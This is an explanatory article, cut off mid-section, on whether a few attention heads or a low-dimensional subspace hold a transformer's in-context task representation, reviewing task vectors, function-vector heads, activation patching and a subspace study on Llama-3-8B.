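# Do a few attention heads or a low-dimensional subspace hold a transformer's grasp of a task, and does this extend to complex tasks?

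## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it can pick up a task from a few examples in the text it receives (the prompt). For example, a capable model continues "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with "Ottawa". Each complete pair matches a city with the capital of its country, but the prompt doesn't contain the word "capital" or name any country. A person solving the puzzle would infer the rule, work out that Oshawa is in Canada, and recall that Canada's capital is Ottawa.

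When a prompt doesn't state a simple task outright, researchers have found the missing information in surprisingly few places inside the model, in a handful of components called attention heads or in a few directions of the long lists of numbers the model computes as it runs. Whether harder tasks work the same way is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terms.

### Inside a transformer

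Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long). These vectors go through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a typical large model. Each layer adds to the vector at each token position and passes the sum on. This running sum is called the residual stream.

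Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. A layer usually contains many heads side by side. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at one position without access to any other. Information can therefore move between words only through attention heads, while an MLP reworks what has already arrived. Leaving some rescaling aside, the residual stream at the top of the stack is

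starting vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

The model uses this final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next, so the model's probability of answering "Ottawa" in the puzzle above depends on how far that token's logit exceeds the others. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one head contributed and test what the model would have answered if that head had contributed something else.

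Induction heads illustrate how attention heads copy information. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns. The earlier head copies into each position a record of the token just before it. The later one, the induction head, uses those records to find the token that followed the current token last time, and raises that token's logit. After "A B … A" the model therefore predicts B. This literal copying cannot solve the Oshawa puzzle, since neither "Oshawa" nor "Ottawa" occurs earlier in the prompt. But Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large models too. They rated their causal evidence as strong for small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models with MLPs was mainly correlational.

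In-context learning here means performing a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Olsson and colleagues use the term more broadly, to mean that a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones. Each worked example is called a shot, so the Oshawa prompt is a two-shot prompt. Experimenters usually supply more.

A latent concept is a variable that determines the right answers but that the prompt never states. In the Oshawa puzzle, the country is one latent concept, and the rule that links the two halves of a pair is another. In "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," it is the constant 4. A model that answers correctly may not have represented any such variable. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* illustrates this with linear regression, where the examples are independent of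 one another once the coefficients are known. The best possible predictor would infer those coefficients. A transformer might do that too, or it might exploit statistical shortcuts. In the Oshawa puzzle, for example, texts about Ontario mention Oshawa and Ottawa together, so a model could choose the capital that most often appears near the word "Oshawa" without first identifying the country as Canada.

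### The conjecture and its two halves

In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) looked for the latent variable itself in two families of task. They gave puzzles like the one about Oshawa to Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, and traced the unstated country to a sparse set of attention heads. They also trained very small transformers on numerical tasks, such as adding a fixed number or continuing a series of points around a circle. In these models, one or two dimensions held nearly all the variation between versions of a task.

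Hong and colleagues (2025) raised the broad claim only as a possibility. In the first version of their paper, released in June 2025, they end the list of contributions by writing that the work "raises the possibility that LLMs can more broadly identify and reuse latent concepts" in a form people can interpret. They leave more varied tasks to future work and note that every concept they tested has an easy human description: a number, a country or a shape. The abstract of that version also mentions "highly localized structures". The abstract of the final version, for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICLR, drops that phrase but keeps the low-dimensional subspaces. It concludes that small and large models "can indeed disentangle and utilize latent concepts" from a handful of examples.

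A testable version of the claim would be that a few attention heads or a low-dimensional subspace captures the latent concept, for complex tasks as well as simple ones. These are two separate claims, called the **head claim** and the **subspace claim** respectively. An activation is any vector the model computes as it runs. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible activations, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in it, so a line has one dimension and a plane has two.

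Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose a single head brings the country to the last position and gives each of forty countries a direction of its own, none of them a combination of the rest. The head claim then holds as well as it possibly could, yet the information fills forty dimensions. Suppose instead that a hundred heads, scattered over the model, each contribute a little along one shared direction *u*. Head 1 adds *a*₁*u*, head 2 adds *a*₂*u*, and so on, and the total is

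(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₁₀₀) *u*,

which lies on a line whatever the amounts are. The subspace claim holds with dimension one, and anyone hunting for a small set of responsible heads will come back empty-handed.

Whether a number of heads or dimensions counts as "few" depends on what it is compared with. In one experiment on Gemma, Hong and colleagues singled out twelve heads, or 0.8% of the total, which is clearly sparse. A count of dimensions has to be compared with both the length of the residual stream and the number of values the concept can take. Forty directions are few out of several thousand, but using them to represent forty countries achieves no compression.

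In the original evidence, each claim rests on a different kind of model. The numerical experiments used transformers with two layers and one head per layer. Two heads are too few to meaningfully test whether a sparse set of heads carries out the task, so these experiments bear only on the subspace claim. In the Gemma experiments, Hong and colleagues swapped the outputs of heads and compared them for similarity, so those results bear chiefly on the head claim. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu et al., 2025) comes closer to joining the two claims by tracking low-dimensional subspaces within localised heads while a model does addition from examples.

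### Activation patching

That a head's output varies with the country does not prove that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run, to see how the output changes. Applied to the Oshawa puzzle, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt, which ends in "Oshawa," and has the right answer "Ottawa". Record the logits.
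2. Run it on an alternative prompt, say one that ends in "Osaka," and has the right answer "Tokyo". Store the output of every head.
3. Run the normal prompt again, but at the last token position overwrite the output of one chosen head with the value stored from the Osaka run. Let everything downstream of that head compute as usual.
4. Compare the logits of "Ottawa" and "Tokyo" with those of the untouched run.

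If the chosen head carries the country, the patched run should drift towards "Tokyo", even though the prompt still ends in "Oshawa,".

To measure the drift, let the normal difference be the logit of "Ottawa" minus the logit of "Tokyo" in the untouched run, and let the patched difference be the same quantity after the swap, each averaged over many pairs of prompts. The measure that Hong and colleagues use, the logit-difference variation, is

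(normal difference − patched difference) / normal difference.

In an invented example, the unpatched run gives "Ottawa" a logit of 18 and "Tokyo" a logit of 10, a normal difference of 8. Patching one head lowers "Ottawa" to 14 and raises "Tokyo" to 12, a patched difference of 2. The variation is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. Patching a head with no influence leaves the difference at 8, so the variation is 0. A variation of 1 means that the patch has made the two logits equal, and anything above 1 means that "Tokyo" now has the higher logit.

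Different outcomes can produce the same score. If the patch had lowered "Ottawa" to 12 and left "Tokyo" at 10, the variation would again be 0.75, but the patch would only have weakened the right answer without replacing Canada with Japan. Hong and colleagues therefore also tracked the rank of the alternative answer among all the tokens the model might produce next.

The choice of the second prompt affects which components the swap identifies. If the prompts differ only in the final country, the swap identifies components that carry the country, whereas if they share the same cities but one has telephone calling codes where the other has capitals, it identifies components that carry the type of answer. Hong and colleagues prefer such swaps to ablation, in which the researcher sets a component to an average value or adds noise to it, because ablation tends to identify low-level components that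 are irrelevant to the question.

Swaps and ablations also support different conclusions. A component is **sufficient** for a behaviour if inserting its activation produces the behaviour, and **necessary** if removing it destroys the behaviour. A head might be sufficient but not necessary if the model has another way to identify the country. Patching in the head's activation from Osaka would yield "Tokyo", but the model would still get from Oshawa to Ottawa with the head deleted. A head can also be necessary but not sufficient. If it only passes on the format of the pairs, deleting it may ruin every answer, but inserting its output elsewhere conveys no country.

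*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* tests sufficiency in a task that applies abstract rules to arbitrary tokens. Wessel took activations from prompts with more examples and patched them into prompts with fewer. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. The inserted activations were therefore enough to produce the behaviour much of the time. Only removing the components they came from can show whether the model would fail without them.

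### Harder tasks, and what would count against the conjecture

A task can be harder than the Oshawa puzzle in several ways, and a result for one may not hold for the others. The task can take more steps of reasoning. Pairs such as "Nantes, Seine" would require going from a city to its country, then to the country's capital, then to the river the capital stands on. The task can have more latent variables. A circle around a fixed centre has one, its radius, and a rectangle has two, its side lengths. The mapping can run both ways. If some pairs in a prompt go from English to French and others from French to English, the single instruction to translate into French doesn't fit them all. The output can also be longer than a word or two, and different parts of it can follow different rules.

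The structure can also be new to the model. Unlike the capital of Canada, which appears many times in any large model's training data, a network of links that an experimenter has just invented between random words is absent from it. The model has to build any representation it uses of that network from the prompt.

The conjecture is doubtful if the number of heads or dimensions a model needs grows quickly as tasks become more complex in these ways. Some growth would not undermine it. Suppose a two-step puzzle needs the twelve heads above, in a model with about 1,500 heads. If every further step added another twelve, a five-step puzzle would need 48, or about 3% of the model, and the head claim would still hold in a slightly weaker form. But if every further step multiplied the number by five, the same puzzle would need all 1,500.

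If three latent variables have ten possible values each, a model that stores them separately, with one direction for each value, needs 30 directions, while a model that stores every combination as a separate item needs 1,000. *Transformers learn factored representations* derives the number and size of the subspaces to expect under rival hypotheses like these and tests them on transformers trained on synthetic data. The models stored factors separately when the factors were conditionally independent, and early in training they tended to use separate storage even where hidden dependencies made it inaccurate. This is encouraging for the subspace claim, though the latent variables of an everyday task may be far from independent (a country and its language, for instance). The number of dimensions may also grow with the number of variants of a task. In the original experiments, Hong and colleagues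 found one dimension for up to 16 different constants in the adding task but three for 32.

The conjecture could also fail if models rely on shortcuts for hard tasks and never form the latent variable. There would then be nothing for a head or a subspace to capture, so counting either would be irrelevant.

The answer affects how well people can check and correct what a model does. A prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and Olsson and colleagues point out that this makes behaviour after a long context hard to anticipate. If the inferred task were always held in a dozen known heads or along a few known directions, a monitor could read it there before the model produced a word, and an engineer could alter it by editing those activations, which is called steering. If the information spreads out as tasks get harder, monitoring and steering become more difficult on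 the tasks that people most want to check. Even knowing where the task is held would not make steering precise. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one feature often affects many concepts even in idealised settings, and that having separate spaces for two features does not prove that one can be steered alone.

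## Single-step word tasks: how few attention heads carry the task

The simplest in-context tasks map one word to another in a single step, such as country to capital, word to antonym, or present tense to past. In a prompt like "France, Paris. Japan, Tokyo. Egypt," the model has no intermediate fact to work out, so the only latent concept is the rule. The oldest and most plentiful evidence for the claim that a few attention heads carry the task comes from these simple tasks, where researchers have both inserted and removed the outputs of a few heads.

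### From a hidden state to ten heads

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model first compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query word. A normal run can't show this, because the residual stream at the last position mixes the rule with the query word, and later layers can still attend to the examples. They therefore ended the prompt with an irrelevant word, "Plum", and an arrow, and stored the residual stream at the arrow after a middle layer. They then gave the model only the real query word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the residual stream at that arrow with the stored vector, called a task vector.

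Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. LLaMA 7B named the right capital 28% of the time when given only the query, 80% with the examples and 82% with the task vector. Accuracy fell much more on some tasks. Pythia 2.8B translated from English to Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples but 26% from the vector. The vector could also override examples. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the inserted vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

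A task vector is the whole residual stream at one position, so it can't show which components wrote the rule there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced it to attention heads by ranking every head in the model:

1. For each task, run the model on 100 ten-shot prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that France might go with Tokyo. No rule now links the pairs. Record the probability that the model gives to the right answer for the query.
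3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record the probability again.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second. The difference is the head's causal effect on that prompt.

If the shuffled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10, and replacing one head raises it to 0.16, that head's effect is 0.06 (the numbers are invented). Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over many prompts and tasks and kept the heads at the top of the list. The function vector for a task *t* is then

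*v*ₜ = sum, over the selected heads, of each head's average output on task *t*.

They added *v*ₜ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested it on prompts with no examples and on prompts with shuffled ones. They counted only queries that the model answers correctly after ten normal examples, so an accuracy of 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces the examples. The results below are averages over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation into French.

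| Model | Heads kept | No examples: without → with the vector | Shuffled examples: without → with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

So about 2% of the heads are enough to trigger the task most of the time. Shuffled examples still show the layout and the kind of answer wanted, which probably explains part of the gap between the two columns. Accuracy also varied widely around the averages. With no examples, the vector brought GPT-J to 83% on capitals but only 20% on past tenses.

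The 2% figure is partly a choice. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levelled off at around ten heads, though some tasks kept improving with more. For the larger models, Todd and colleagues scaled the number roughly in proportion to the total, so the hundred heads used in Llama 2 70B are not a measured minimum. However, the sparsity doesn't seem to depend on their ranking method. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) ranked heads by how far their output departs from what their average attention over a large body of text would predict. This ranking doesn't use the right answer and needs only a single run of the model, yet vectors built from the top heads transferred tasks about as well as vectors built from causally ranked heads.

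Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over tasks, so they use the same ten heads in GPT-J for capitals, antonyms and plurals. Knowing which heads matter therefore doesn't reveal which task the model has inferred. That information lies in the direction of the heads' combined output, so even in the simplest case the claim about heads partly depends on the claim about subspaces.

### What the vector contains

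A function vector could be no more than a push towards likely answers, such as a vector that raises the logits of all capital cities. The antonym task rules out one simple version of this idea, in which the model moves from word to word by adding a fixed offset. If adding *a* to the vector for "big" gave "small", and adding *a* to "small" gave "big", then

big + *a* + *a* = big,

so *a* would have to be zero. Yet a single function vector does produce antonyms in both directions. Adding it to late layers has almost no effect, which suggests that layers in the middle of the model must do further work on it before an answer comes out.

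Todd and colleagues also converted each function vector directly into scores over the vocabulary. The capitals vector favoured "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", while the vector for translation into French produced nonsense. They then built new vectors that matched each original's hundred highest-scoring words. The new capitals vector worked fairly well, scoring 58% against the original's 83%, but the new antonyms vector scored only 5% against 48%. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this comparison to 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors routinely steered models to the right answer even when the same kind of conversion could not recover that answer at any intermediate layer. A monitor that looks for answer words inside the model could therefore miss a task the model is about to carry out.

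This evidence suggests that a function vector works like a call to a procedure that the later layers already contain. Todd and colleagues tried to build vectors for new tasks by adding and subtracting existing ones. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J the result reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples. The same method failed for "give the antonym of the last word", reaching 7% compared with 25% from examples. Vectors for simple tasks can sometimes be combined into one for a harder task, but it seems hard to predict when this will work.

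Hendel and colleagues noted that their tasks were simple and had one-token answers, and warned that complex cases might need more than one vector. Researchers have since found that structured outputs need several vectors.

### Removing heads

Inserting a vector tests whether the heads are sufficient. The best evidence on whether they are necessary comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights by replacing each head's output with its average over all tasks, which erases whatever distinguishes one task from another. They ranked the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so they did not fit the ranking to the test tasks.

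Yin and Steinhardt's main comparison was between function-vector heads and induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had proposed as the main source of in-context learning. To score a head for induction, they gave the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly, during the second pass, the head attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first pass. They scored heads for function vectors by the causal effect described above. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads on the two scores did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores do correlate, though, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

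This correlation had misled earlier researchers. Removing induction heads lowers accuracy, but some of those heads also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell little more than it did when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally.

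They attribute the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to a difference in measures. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and on that broader measure, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. For tasks learned from a handful of examples, the evidence suggests that function-vector heads matter more.

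In the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and lost that behaviour as their causal effect grew. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, but this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads scored low on induction throughout training.

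The heads that matter may handle different parts of the task. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied classification, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative". A model has to recognise which labels are available and learn which one fits the text. Each label corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit, and together these directions span a small subspace. Yang and colleagues defined recognition heads as those with the largest output inside that subspace, and learning heads as those whose output within it points away from the wrong labels and towards the right one.

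Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30%. Tests with altered prompts gave consistent results. Removing learning heads had little effect when Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts so that there was nothing to learn from them, and the same was true of removing recognition heads when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1".

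Across seven datasets, the recognition heads stayed largely the same while the learning heads varied widely. So a fixed set of heads may signal the type of answer, while the heads that determine the answer itself change with the task. The split may look different for word tasks. A classification prompt shows every possible answer, but the capital of Egypt appears nowhere in the examples, so recognising the type of answer helps the model less. When Yang and colleagues tested writing short reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers, vectors from the learning heads steered the model better than vectors from the recognition heads, the reverse of the result on classification.

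Yang and colleagues also found that removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing recognition heads. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but the two results may be compatible. In classification, the right label usually occurs earlier in the prompt, so copying helps, and Yang and colleagues did not spare the heads that serve both functions. They cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found that the two scores were correlated and that the top-scoring heads overlapped very little.

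### How the examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how several examples become one vector. They took the function vector of a single prompt, then blocked attention so that the last position could see only one example and the query, and took the vector again. Repeating this for each of the *n* examples gave *n* smaller vectors, and they tested whether

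*v* ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*,

where *v* is the vector of the full prompt, *v*₁ comes from the first example alone, and the weights *w* depend only on an example's place in the prompt. They measured the fit by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Between the real vector and the weighted sum, it averaged at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation. Some resemblance is unsurprising, since all the examples illustrate the same task, but the fit passed a check against a null hypothesis. More importantly, inserting the reconstructed vector into a prompt without examples restored most of the effect of the real one.

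So each example contributes its own estimate of the task, and the heads combine the estimates. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already conjectured that task vectors form as linear combinations of the examples. Combining estimates works well when the examples agree, but it may also explain why a single vector fails on two-way mappings, where half the pairs run in the opposite direction.

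In ordinary prompts, the function-vector heads mostly give recent examples more weight in the blend. Wang and colleagues then built prompts in which two examples out of three were ambiguous. In a capitalisation task, for instance, "Paris, Paris" fits both capitalising and copying, while "apple, Apple" fits only capitalising. In these prompts, the heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, wherever they appeared.

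An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier one. The content it then copies is called the value. When Wang and colleagues gave the ambiguous examples keys taken from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared and attention went back to following position. The preference exists even when the examples can't exchange information, but it is sharper when they can. To find out why this exchange improves the function vector, they let it affect only the queries and keys, only the values, or both. Changes to the queries and keys helped most consistently, by improving which examples the head copied from. Changes to the values helped on some tasks but not others.

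### The same concept in another format

If a function vector represents a concept such as "antonym", it should stay much the same however the prompt presents the task. Todd and colleagues found some evidence of this when they took function vectors from one prompt layout and tried them on 20 others, which differed in labels and punctuation. GPT-J's accuracy without examples rose from 6% to 40%. The antonym vector also worked in running text. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 68% of the time with the vector and 0.3% of the time without it.

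In all of these tests, the model still has to write out the answer word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format more drastically by presenting seven concepts as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They compared the function vectors in four Llama and Qwen models. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so format shaped the direction far more than the concept did. They first reported this dependence on format in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025).

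They then looked for heads whose output does follow the concept. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts and scored how well the similarities matched an ideal pattern, in which two prompts are alike if they share a concept and unlike otherwise. They summed the outputs of the best-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different ones. In each of the four models, between zero and four heads were in the top 20 of both kinds.

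A test with conflicting cues shows how the two kinds of vector differ. The prompt contained three antonym pairs, then two English-to-French translations, then the word "salty". With no vector added, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 49% probability to the start of a French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors taken from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

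| Source of the antonym vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms ("su" and "dou", the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*), and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector made "sweet" more likely every time. But concept vectors generally steered less strongly than function vectors in the matching format. They also did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task the prompt already contains but not to introduce one.

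This is the main objection to treating function-vector heads as the place where a model holds the concept, and it is a serious one, but near-right angles don't prove that the vectors share nothing. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part and a concept part, all at right angles to one another, and the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Two different concepts in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while the same concept in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even though its concept part is identical in both. Opiełka and colleagues also patched heads across formats, such as from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, and again found the function-vector heads and not the concept heads. Something useful about the task must therefore carry over between formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing directions would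 show how much of it is a common concept.

The objection counts more against the subspace claim than the head claim. The same small set of heads drives the task in every format tested, but their output needs new directions as formats are added. Some difference between formats may be expected, because the correct next token in a multiple-choice prompt is an option's letter, and a vector that triggers a letter could reasonably differ from one that triggers an antonym.

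Replacing the examples with an instruction also changes the heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from examples. The instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only seven in common in the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and four in the two 8-billion-parameter ones. Four is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. In these larger models, the instruction and example sets together contain 36 heads, or 3.5% of the model, so the total is still small, though it grows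 with the number of ways of posing the task.

Adding both vectors at once usually helped more than adding either one, as expected if they carry different information. Some of that gain may come from the stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. The two sets of heads are also not interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the instruction heads' outputs on example prompts, and from the example heads' outputs on instruction prompts. The first kind mostly lost less accuracy than the second. The instruction heads thus seem to pick up a fair amount about the task from examples, more than the example heads pick up from instructions.

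Function-vector heads seem to act more like a trigger that depends on the form of the request than like a store of the abstract concept. The concept heads' role is unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that they may detect the concept and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out. In that case, the trigger would depend on an abstract representation after all. Alternatively, the concept heads may belong to a backup route that ordinary prompts don't need. The patching results fit this second explanation slightly better, since restoring a concept head's output did little to restore the task. But patching a single head would also have little effect if that head works only in combination with others. A more direct test would be to remove the concept heads as a group and check whether the function vector still forms.

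## Thirty-four factual relations in one subspace of Llama-3-8B

In May 2026 a research team looked for a single small subspace of Llama-3-8B that serves 34 kinds of factual relation, and found one with about 70 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Copying only the activations in those dimensions from a prompt with good examples into a prompt with scrambled ones restored most of the lost accuracy. No other experiment tests the subspace claim so directly on a family of tasks. A function vector induces one task at a time, so a collection of them doesn't show how many dimensions a family of tasks takes up together. But there are good reasons to suspect that much of what the subspace holds is the answer to each question rather than the task.

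### A linear model with few coordinates

The team started from a simple mathematical model. Each task turns a list of *d* numbers, *x*, into one number, *y*, by multiplying every entry of *x* by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights of different tasks have nothing in common, a learner has to estimate all *d* of them afresh for each task. The model assumes instead that

*w* = *U*β,

where *w* is the list of *d* weights, *U* is a fixed table with *d* rows and *r* columns that all the tasks share, and β is a list of *r* numbers, the concept coordinates, that differ from task to task. In an invented example, *x* describes a house by 1,000 measurements and each task is to predict prices in a different city. If cities differ only in how much buyers pay for space, quiet, light and a short commute, then *r* is 4.

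A learner that knows *U* has only β left to estimate. With *M* examples whose answers contain random noise of size σ, the main part of its error is proportional to

σ√(*r*/*M*).

For the houses, 100 examples give √(4/100) = 0.2, however many measurements describe each house. When *U* is unknown, a learner can use ridge regression, a standard method that fits all *d* weights while penalising large ones. The team proved that its prediction splits exactly into a part that depends on the *r* coordinates and a "leakage" from the other directions. The leakage stays small if the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input are nearly uncorrelated. However, the bound on the leakage also grows with the total variation in the irrelevant directions, so *d* can still matter indirectly.

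These theorems are about regression, and the team presents their extension to transformers as a hypothesis to test. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to transformers in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, where they analyse a simplified one with a single linear attention layer. It can handle regression tasks from subspaces at new angles if its training tasks came from a union of subspaces, but not if they came from a single Gaussian distribution. Both theories assume that the tasks are low-dimensional, so only an experiment can show whether a language model represents factual relations this way.

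### Patching 73 dimensions

The relations came from CounterFact, a dataset of facts introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Each fact links a subject to an object, as "country to capital" links France to Paris. The team used 90 test queries for each of the 34 relations, with 12 examples in every prompt. All the examples in a clean prompt follow the same relation. The corrupted prompts keep the layout and length but remove the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers.

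They first copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. This did almost nothing up to layer 14, had some effect from layer 15 to 20, and worked increasingly well after layer 21. They chose layer 30 for the main experiment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for this model, so counting from zero, layer 30 is the second to last.

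To find the subspace, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the clean prompts and store the residual stream at the last token of each. Call the table of these vectors *H*.
2. For each prompt, take the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the correct answer. Call the table of these vectors *Y*.
3. Compute the cross-covariance *C* = *H*ᵀ*Y*/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. It records how activations and correct answers vary together.
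4. Apply singular value decomposition, which breaks *C* into separate directions and gives each a strength *s*. Keep the strongest directions until the sum of their *s*² reaches 98% of the total.

In the main run, 73 directions were enough. The patch then moves the corrupted state towards the clean one, but only along those directions:

patched state = corrupted state + *P*(clean state − corrupted state),

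where *P* discards everything outside the chosen subspace. The recovery rate is the share of the lost accuracy that the patch restores. Accuracy was 40.0% on corrupted prompts, 66.0% on clean ones and 60.5% after the patch, so

recovery = (60.5 − 40.0) / (66.0 − 40.0) = 20.5 / 26.0 = 78.8%.

| Part of the clean state copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
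| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it (the complement) | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The team also tried to redirect the model from one relation to another. For subjects that take part in two relations, they ran the model on the first relation and inserted the state from a run on the same subject with the second. Patching the learned subspace produced the second relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% for one fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch. The number of dimensions therefore can't explain the effect, which depends heavily on the choice of directions.

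Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. The same procedure selected 45 of 3,584 dimensions at the model's 27th layer. Patching them raised accuracy from 32.5% to 53.0%, closing 83.7% of the gap to the 57.0% accuracy on clean prompts. Patching the remaining dimensions lowered accuracy to 21.0%.

The complement also contains useful information, despite the zero in the table. In another test on Llama, the team measured how the examples change the state, split that change into the parts inside and outside the subspace, and added each part separately to a run without examples. With 12 examples, the inside part raised accuracy to about 66% and the outside part to 58%, compared with 75% for the full prompt. If accuracy without examples was again about 40%, the complement alone supplied roughly half of the gain. The two separate gains would then add up to more than the full prompt's gain, so some of the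 useful information must be in both parts.

The team therefore calls the subspace a dominant but not exclusive mediator. They write that their findings on in-context learning (ICL) "do not imply that full ICL circuits are low-dimensional", and they don't claim that any particular number of dimensions is the true one. The experiment also leaves open whether a few attention heads hold the model's grasp of a task, because any number of heads could have written to those 73 directions.

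### Does the subspace hold the task or the answer?

A 73-dimensional subspace is small within the model's 4,096 dimensions but large for 34 relations. Subtracting the overall average state from each relation's average gives 34 vectors that add up to zero (if each relation has equally many queries), so they span at most 33 dimensions. Any further dimensions must reflect differences between queries that share a relation, such as France and Japan in the capitals task. The paper's theory has a similar limit, since recovering *r* concept coordinates requires at least *r* tasks.

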